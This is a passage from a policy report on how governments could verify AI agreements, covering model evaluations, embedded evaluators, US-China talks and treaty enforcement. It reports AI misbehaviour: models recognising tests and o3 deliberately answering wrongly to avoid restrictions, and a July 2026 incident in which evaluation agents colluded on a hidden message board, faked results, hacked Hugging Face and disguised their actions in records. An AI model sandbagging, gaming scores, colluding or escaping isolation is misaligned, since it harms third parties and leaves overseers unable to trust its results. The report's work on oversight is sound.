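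Verifying claims about training is further off. To confirm that a run stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP or left out certain data, inspectors would have to replay samples of it on trusted machines, despite the rounding differences, and show that the transcript was complete. The May workshop treated evidence about training as a subject for future research. To verify that a country is conducting no large training run anywhere, inspectors would also have to find any undeclared sites. Neither a rerun nor a chip's own records can establish a user's purpose.

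## Model evaluations as evidence of compliance

Power meters and reruns show how much a developer computes. A government may care more about what the finished model can do, such as break into a power company's network or help an amateur make a pathogen. Testers can measure this directly with a model evaluation, in which they give the model tasks and score the results. A rule could then forbid anyone to use or publish a model that scores too high. A reliable test of capability would be a better basis for such a rule than compute, which is only a rough guide to danger.

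### What a pass or a failure proves

Completing a dangerous task shows that a model is capable of it, but failing is weaker evidence that it is incapable, because the testers may have worded the task badly, allowed too little time or left out a tool the model needed. Capability elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance through better instructions, tools, repeated attempts or further training. A developer that wants to prove its model harmless can offer only failures as evidence.

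Chance alone leaves some doubt about an evaluation's result, as it does when inspectors sample chips. A model that succeeds 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 100 attempts in a row. Inspectors who see 100 failures therefore cannot confidently rule out that the model would succeed about 30 times in 1,000 attempts, and an attacker may need only one success. This calculation also assumes that the model does not perform worse in the test than it does in use.

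Testers often have too little time for thorough elicitation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, complained of this after testing OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR expected that more elicitation would raise o3's scores, and it did not consider pre-release testing enough by itself to manage the risks.

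Users also keep improving a model after its release. Researchers led by Tom Davidson estimated in 2023 that most of the techniques they surveyed, such as giving a model tools, raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, said in October 2026 that better software around a weaker model could let it outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

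Testers can try to improve a model's dangerous capabilities before others do. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120B in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model still fell short of o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level. This is much better evidence than a test of the unmodified model, but it covers only the techniques the researchers knew in 2025.

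### Testing a partner and testing a rival

Developers have cooperated willingly in most evaluations so far. OpenAI has given outside teams early versions of its models since GPT-4 and lets them use their own methods. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers volunteered their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning, and approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. A company usually gains from learning about a fault before its customers do, even if it may dislike the result.

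A government that is breaking a treaty has no such reason to help. It could submit a weaker version of its model, withhold the reasoning or train the model to fail. Its rivals can test the model without its permission only if it has published the weights. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, ran DeepSeek's published models on its own servers and found them behind the best American models on almost every test. The tests did not cover models DeepSeek had not released. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, DeepSeek described its V4 model of April 2026 as three to six months behind the leaders. An outsider could check this for V4 but not for whatever DeepSeek was using internally.

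### How Volkswagen's cars passed

Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that could recognise an official emissions test. The software used readings such as speed, engine running time and the position of the steering wheel, which nobody turns when a car is driven on rollers in a laboratory. The car ran its emission controls fully when the readings matched a test and cut them back on the road.

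Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting portable instruments in three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Their 2014 report gave these results for nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases:

| Car | Road emissions compared with the US limit |
|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | At or below the limit, except on one hilly route |

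Both Volkswagens had met the limit in a California government laboratory. The company blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a repair, but California officials retested them and found little improvement. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval of its 2016 diesel models. It pleaded guilty in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties.

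The researchers did not need Volkswagen's help, because anyone could get one of the cars and drive it on the road with instruments the company did not control. The regulators could also withhold something Volkswagen needed. The AI equivalent of a road test is watching a model during ordinary work. Outsiders can do some of this with a public chatbot, but not with a model that a company or an army uses only on its own computers.

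### Models that recognise tests

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect tests, but a language model can learn to recognise them without anyone intending it. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro, given one record of a test and one of real use, would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5's output mentioned that it might be in a test in about 13% of the records from one set of automated safety checks. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signals linked to recognising tests, it misbehaved somewhat more often.

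Some models have also underperformed deliberately. In the same month, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, described a chemistry test in which o3 chose wrong answers after reading that a high score could prevent its release. They also trained o3 to stop acting covertly, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model recognised tests more often, and this alone reduced covert actions, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that alignment tests in general make it hard to tell whether training has made models safer or only taught them to do well on the tests.

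In late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published the exercise that most resembles a dispute between rivals. One team prepared models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and a second team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Further training on correct answers recovered the hidden performance, but it sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so an inspector who treated every rise as proof of cheating would accuse innocent developers. A treaty could avoid that problem by applying its limit to the score after further training, whatever caused the rise. Inspectors would then need permission to train the model, which is far more access than most outside testers have had.

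### Whether the tested model is the one in use

A result is useful only if it applies to the model people use. In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model placed second in LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes. Meta had tuned that version for conversation and released a different one, which placed 32nd. The testers had assumed that the name referred to a single model, so the mismatch could arise without a break-in or a forged signature.

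Developers also keep changing a model while others test it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers of o3 had received early versions as well as the final candidates for release. Attestation or recomputation could confirm that an answer came from particular weights. But the same weights behave differently with different instructions, tools or safety filters, so inspectors would have to check those too.

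### The break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in a routine evaluation at OpenAI attacked another company, Hugging Face. The evaluation used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must exploit given software flaws and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents were copies of OpenAI's models, each working on its own task and supposedly isolated from the rest. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them set up a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined the attack.

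Many of these agents had impossible tasks because nobody could exploit the flaw they were given. Within hours the group had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. The agents wrongly believed that the scoring program would also read the records of their work and reject a flag they had not earned. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, and less to steal answers.

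The agents were trying to inflate their scores, and a success proves a capability only if the model cannot fool the scorer. These agents plainly had considerable hacking skill, but an automatic score would not have distinguished the skill they used to cheat from the skill the benchmark was supposed to measure.

Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, they had disguised a few of their own actions as different ones, though only as small experiments. By 19 July agents had gained administrator rights on the computers that hosted the message board, and OpenAI copied the messages for the investigators the next day. METR thinks it unlikely that agents had altered the messages in any important way but cannot rule it out.

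When a developer tests a model on its own systems, an inspector has to rely on those systems for evidence. A dishonest operator could tamper with them, and after July so could the model. UN inspectors in Iraq installed their own cameras. Inspectors of AI models would similarly need to keep the scoring program and records on machines that neither the operator nor the model could access.

METR's investigation also depended heavily on OpenAI. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days on site over three visits. OpenAI set the dates they could examine. They began with about 285 transcripts. After they reported gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 from a broader search, which led them to revise the report substantially. They could not question the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down. The transcripts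 were so long that they had to use another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse them. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had made up most of the remaining 5% of the agents, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled them.

The agreed scope did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation would include this question and could take weeks or months. METR stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions. UNSCOM did not face this particular pressure, because it did not need Iraq to invite it back.

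Testing only finished models would have missed most of this incident. OpenAI never intended to release the internal model, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the incident because it began much earlier in development. GPT-5.6 Sol had been through outside tests. Its safety report, dated 9 July, included an assessment of deception and sabotage, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*. The message board had appeared on the evening of 8 July.

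### What evaluators may see and publish

After the incident, developers began to host embedded evaluators, outside staff who work in a company's offices for weeks or months. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions.

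METR began its work at Anthropic in August. Its staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal figures on computing, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed. No test of a single model could have provided that estimate, and governments would need this kind of information if they agreed to slow AI development.

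METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows that an invited evaluator can publish unwelcome findings. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to report the removal, but readers still have to take its word for much of the argument.

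OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and retest its monitoring. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists what they will examine, including whether training rewards models for subverting their developers and whether any model has tried to do so inside the company.

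The fourth assessor, the research non-profit Transluce, agreed to a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may study at least one internal-only model but may not publish results about it. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

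These evaluators have different powers from treaty inspectors:

| | Right of entry | What they may examine | Who gets the full findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Company's invitation | Much of what internal risk staff see | Anthropic; the public gets a redacted report |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four-month agreement | Selected models, records and staff | OpenAI; the public gets two reports, subject to redaction |
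| Transluce at OpenAI | Six-week agreement | A handful of models, selected tests and records | OpenAI's board committee; the public gets results on released models |
| INF inspectors | Treaty | Agreed missile sites | Their own government |
| UNSCOM in Iraq | Security Council resolution | Any site, without notice | Security Council |

In some ways, evaluators see more than INF inspectors did. The inspectors counted and measured missiles, but they could not interview the designers or read their files. A company can allow evaluators this access because it trusts METR with its secrets, and it would be unlikely to trust inspectors from a rival state in the same way. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between openness and security still exists, but the companies have avoided it by choosing their own evaluators.

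The last column matters most for a treaty. INF inspectors told their own government everything they saw. A Chinese official who reads METR's report on Anthropic gets its conclusions without most of the best evidence. Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners, but those examiners have access by law, while METR has it only by Anthropic's permission. EconoTimes notes that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but decides which material falls into the categories it may redact. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support such evaluators.

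Critics have been harder on OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, who runs the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read the staff's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the access falls short of the promise. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also asked assessors to give developers time to fix problems before publishing. Such a delay is sensible for a security flaw, but a treaty violator could use it to remove evidence.

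Short visits can miss violations because a developer can postpone forbidden work until the visitors leave. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter.

Governments also take part in testing. Developers had already worked voluntarily with the American and British institutes when a US order of June 2026 provided for government review of models before release. But a pre-release review does not cover a model that its developer keeps for internal use, like the one behind most of the July attack. Chinese officials would also have little reason to trust an American agency's approval unless they could repeat the tests.

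### Which difficulties evaluations address

Evaluations are most useful when limits become outdated. Better algorithms can bring a dangerous model under a compute threshold, but a good test still detects its capability. Testers have to keep writing new tasks as models master the old ones. Evaluations help less with the unclear line between offensive and defensive uses. They can identify a model that writes working exploits, but attackers and defenders both want such a model, and testing it does not reveal who will use it.

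How much evaluations expose secrets depends on how thorough they are. Testers can question a model over a network connection without receiving its weights, so a simple test reveals little. The British exercise and the July incident both suggest that a reliable test requires permission to train the model and access to its unedited reasoning and development records, which are among the things developers most want to protect. The tests can be sensitive too, because a government that wrote a realistic test of weapon-making skills would show its rival which steps it considers hardest.

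Copying a model costs almost nothing, and an evaluation cannot stop anyone with the weights from fine-tuning a copy after the original passes. Evaluations also provide no way to enforce a limit once a violation is found. The regulators who caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests could keep its new cars off the market, whereas METR can publish a finding but cannot stop a training run.

Above all, testers can examine only the models they know about. A government could submit a mediocre model for testing and keep a better one on an undeclared server, which could be small because a few chips can run a leading model. To show that a list of models was complete, inspectors would need chip records, network taps or people willing to talk, like the Soviet defectors. Von Arx values conversations with employees for a similar reason: "They tell you what you're missing." But if an OpenAI employee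 whom the company has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

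## Whether governments would accept inspection and act on violations

METR and Apollo Research work inside AI companies because the companies invited them. By early December 2026 the United States and China had started to talk, but neither had agreed to let the other's inspectors into a data centre, and they had set no penalty for training a dangerous model.

### What governments and companies have agreed

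AI safety talks were one of the main results of a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In late September, after Xi Jinping visited Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which match almost word for word. The main difference is that the American one uses the term "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred name for AI.

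The White House fact sheet does not define an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Neither government has said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Nobody checks whether a government reports its incidents. A fuller proposal, IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would include technical officials and company representatives, who would review each incident afterwards.

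The channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese company instead, a quick warning might have kept Beijing from treating the break-in as an attack by the American government.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to stay under human control but mentions no military agreement. Joe Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding in November 2024 that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons (GZERO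 Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*).

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work. It would be very hard to verify, because someone who sees a missile launch cannot tell whether an officer or a program chose the target, and few armies would open their command software to a rival. The two sides may keep the promise anyway, since a leader has good reason not to hand such decisions to a machine.

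The White House Accord on Super Intelligence comes closest to outside checking. It is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on 29 September. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. But each company hires its own auditor, and the Accord gives China no means of checking American companies.

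Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The United States and China did not sign. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text contains no deadlines or common risk limits, so an inspector would have little to measure compliance against.

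On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a global AI framework with independent oversight within a year (Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026)). This is a request, so there is nothing yet to verify. American support looks unlikely. Four days earlier Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed anything that would "control and stifle" AI (IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026)). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

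### The dispute over slowing down

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they were particularly worried about AI systems designing their own successors faster than people could understand or control them.

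The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build "technical and governance tools" for pacing such development, but did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want the option later. IFP, a Washington think tank, similarly recommends using the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

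The signatories said "intense competitive pressure" prevents any company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, although both would gain if both cooperated. The main arguments it gives against slowing are that roughly 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, and that an American slowdown could hand the lead to China, whose developers publish the weights of increasingly capable models.

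Better verification would address only some of these concerns. If the United States could confirm that China was also slowing down, it would have less reason to fear losing its lead. But investors would still lose money in a slowdown, even if everyone complied. Trump has also said he is reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The United States could lose that lead under an equal limit on both countries, even if neither cheated.

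### A joint paper by American and Chinese researchers

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how the US and Chinese governments could turn broad safety goals into specific claims that each could check. Twelve American, Chinese and other researchers wrote the paper, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November 2026.

Shih and colleagues describe oversight, proof and infrastructure as three approaches that could work together. Researchers are already developing methods that roughly correspond to these, including METR's review of Anthropic's internal records (oversight), zero-knowledge proofs (proof) and network taps (infrastructure). Shih and colleagues acknowledge that some methods are much less mature than others, and say that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing, and the involvement of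 officials and companies.

The paper also draws on the two countries' mixed record of cooperation. In the mid-1990s American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories worked together on ways to guard and account for nuclear material, and in 1998 they demonstrated a system in Beijing. The scientists could cooperate safely on this subject, but suspicion about other secrets ended the project after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

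Nuclear inspection in China has lasted longer. *Local detours on a narrow path* suggests it as a precedent for AI, because the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Chinese civilian plants even though the country's own regulators have little independence. But China is a recognised nuclear power and chooses which plants to offer for inspection. The arrangement shows that Chinese officials can work with foreign inspectors, but not that they would let inspectors into sites the government wants to keep secret.

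### What a strict agreement would demand

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute shows how much more a ban would require. The institute is a non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until developers can build it safely, and the halt could last decades.

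The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its first executive council. Their intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity data, informers and challenge inspections, which are visits that one party can demand when it suspects another. Owners would have to move all but the smallest groups of chips to monitored sites. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to these chips, but might need fewer visits once engineers had developed reliable on-chip mechanisms.

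Scher and colleagues argue that voluntary registration would not be enough, because each government would assume that the other was hiding chips. They also want the agreement to cover the whole world. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that someone else might catch up a couple of years into a pause by both countries.

The draft would ban research into more capable general AI. To enforce the ban, inspectors would interview researchers and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm could be evidence of secret research. People could still use existing models, and developers could still work on specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

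Countries outside the coalition would face export controls on chips and chip-making equipment. Members would respond to a violator first with diplomacy and sanctions. If these failed, they could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the violator's work, and Scher and colleagues cite past interventions against countries that broke weapons agreements.

They acknowledge that no government is ready for all this and propose starting with measures to build confidence and share information. The incident channel would fit that first stage, but it is far less intrusive than letting foreign inspectors stay beside the chips.

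### Objections on sovereignty and secrecy

Governments have agreed to strong inspection rights in treaties while keeping ways to avoid inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. A 1998 American law nevertheless lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. As of 2025, no member had ever used this treaty right to demand an inspection. The United States also rejected the bioweapons Protocol in 2001, at a time when the Protocol's inspections could have drawn attention to secret defence projects.

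The draft by Scher and colleagues would leave much of the checking to the American and Chinese governments. Neither would have to rely on an international agency's findings, which partly addresses Kratsios's worry about global control. But each would have to admit the other's inspectors, so the objection to foreign inspectors on home soil would remain.

A government could also misuse its new powers over data centres and researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the United States already inspects nuclear plants and restricts the publication of some nuclear research. They add that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. This argument gives readers less reason to accept the surveillance if they doubt that superintelligence will arrive soon.

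Scher and colleagues concede that inspections could leak sensitive information. Dong is more optimistic, arguing in the Chinese commentary *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. That is true of narrow claims, but one such proof for a single long answer would take days, and no current method covers a whole data centre. A strict agreement signed soon would therefore depend on inspectors, despite the risk of leaks.

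### How little time there would be to respond

Even governments willing to act on violations might respond too slowly. To stop a violator, they would have to act within its breakout time, which is how long it needs to reach a forbidden capability after deciding to break the rules. Suppose a government expelled the inspectors from sites with a million H100s. At the speeds assumed earlier, and with good connections between the sites, those chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days and one of 10²⁷ in about a month. The United States took five years to go from accusing Russia of violating the INF Treaty with a cruise missile to leaving the treaty.

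Coe and Vaynman's model shows why speed matters so much. In it, the chance that cheating ends the deal in a given period is

λ + τ(1 − λ)

where *λ* is again the chance that cheating succeeds and *τ* the chance of detecting it before it does. If *λ* is 0.1, improving detection from 50% to 90% raises the total from 0.55 to 0.91. If *λ* is 0.9, the same improvement raises it only from 0.95 to 0.99. Better monitoring therefore deters little when a cheat can finish before anyone reacts.

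Governments could lengthen the breakout time by dismantling AI chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using current AI, and are optimistic that good verification and political will would make up for the shorter warning. The available responses differ greatly in speed:

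| Response | Effect on a training run already under way | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions and visa bans | Probably none for months | The run may finish first |
| Ending chip exports | None on chips already delivered | China makes some of its own |
| Refusing new chip licences | Could stop it within a week or so | Every chip needs a lock that its owner cannot remove |
| Sabotage or military attack | Could stop it within hours | Could start a war |
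| Leaving the agreement | None | Frees everyone else to break the limit |

The threat to end chip exports may also be losing force. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips as it tried to build its own supply, though he thought China was probably many years behind. Chinese companies had still applied for licences for millions of American chips, so an end to exports would hurt them.

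Threats of force would be most credible against small countries. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq then expanded its secret nuclear work. An attack on an American or Chinese data centre could lead to war between nuclear powers. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that fear of sabotage could deter a state from racing ahead. This works only if each side can recognise what would lead the other to act, which is hard when banned training looks like ordinary use.

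### Acting before the weights exist

Sanctions cannot undo a finished training run, because the violator can copy the weights and could not prove that it had deleted them. Other governments could still try to limit how many chips the violator uses to run the model, but Scher and colleagues expect controls on running models to be more invasive than controls on training. Most such limits would not stop a model that can do damage on a few chips.

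A credible response would therefore have to begin at signs of preparation, such as missing chips, a cut cable on a monitoring device or inspectors turned away. The parties would need to agree beforehand that obstruction is itself a violation. Otherwise a government could spend the whole breakout time arguing about access, as Iraq did for years with UN inspectors.

Acting so early increases the risk of punishing an innocent country. A faulty sensor can look like tampering, and a government may keep inspectors out of a room to protect lawful secrets. The first steps should therefore be quick and reversible, such as stopping the chips at one site for a few days while inspectors investigate. A pause would cost an honest operator some money, but it would give other governments time to examine the evidence before considering sanctions or force.

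Penalties are more believable if they take effect automatically. The oil embargo on Iraq was already in place, so inspectors did not need a new vote each time Iraq obstructed them. Expiring chip licences would work similarly, if the United States and China could first agree on who signs them.

The two governments would also have to decide who judges a violation. On a council with only two members, neither could outvote the other, so each government would probably reach its own verdict, as under the INF Treaty and the 2015 pledge on commercial hacking. A joint technical team could at least establish what had happened at a site before politicians argued about it, if both governments had agreed to let the team in.
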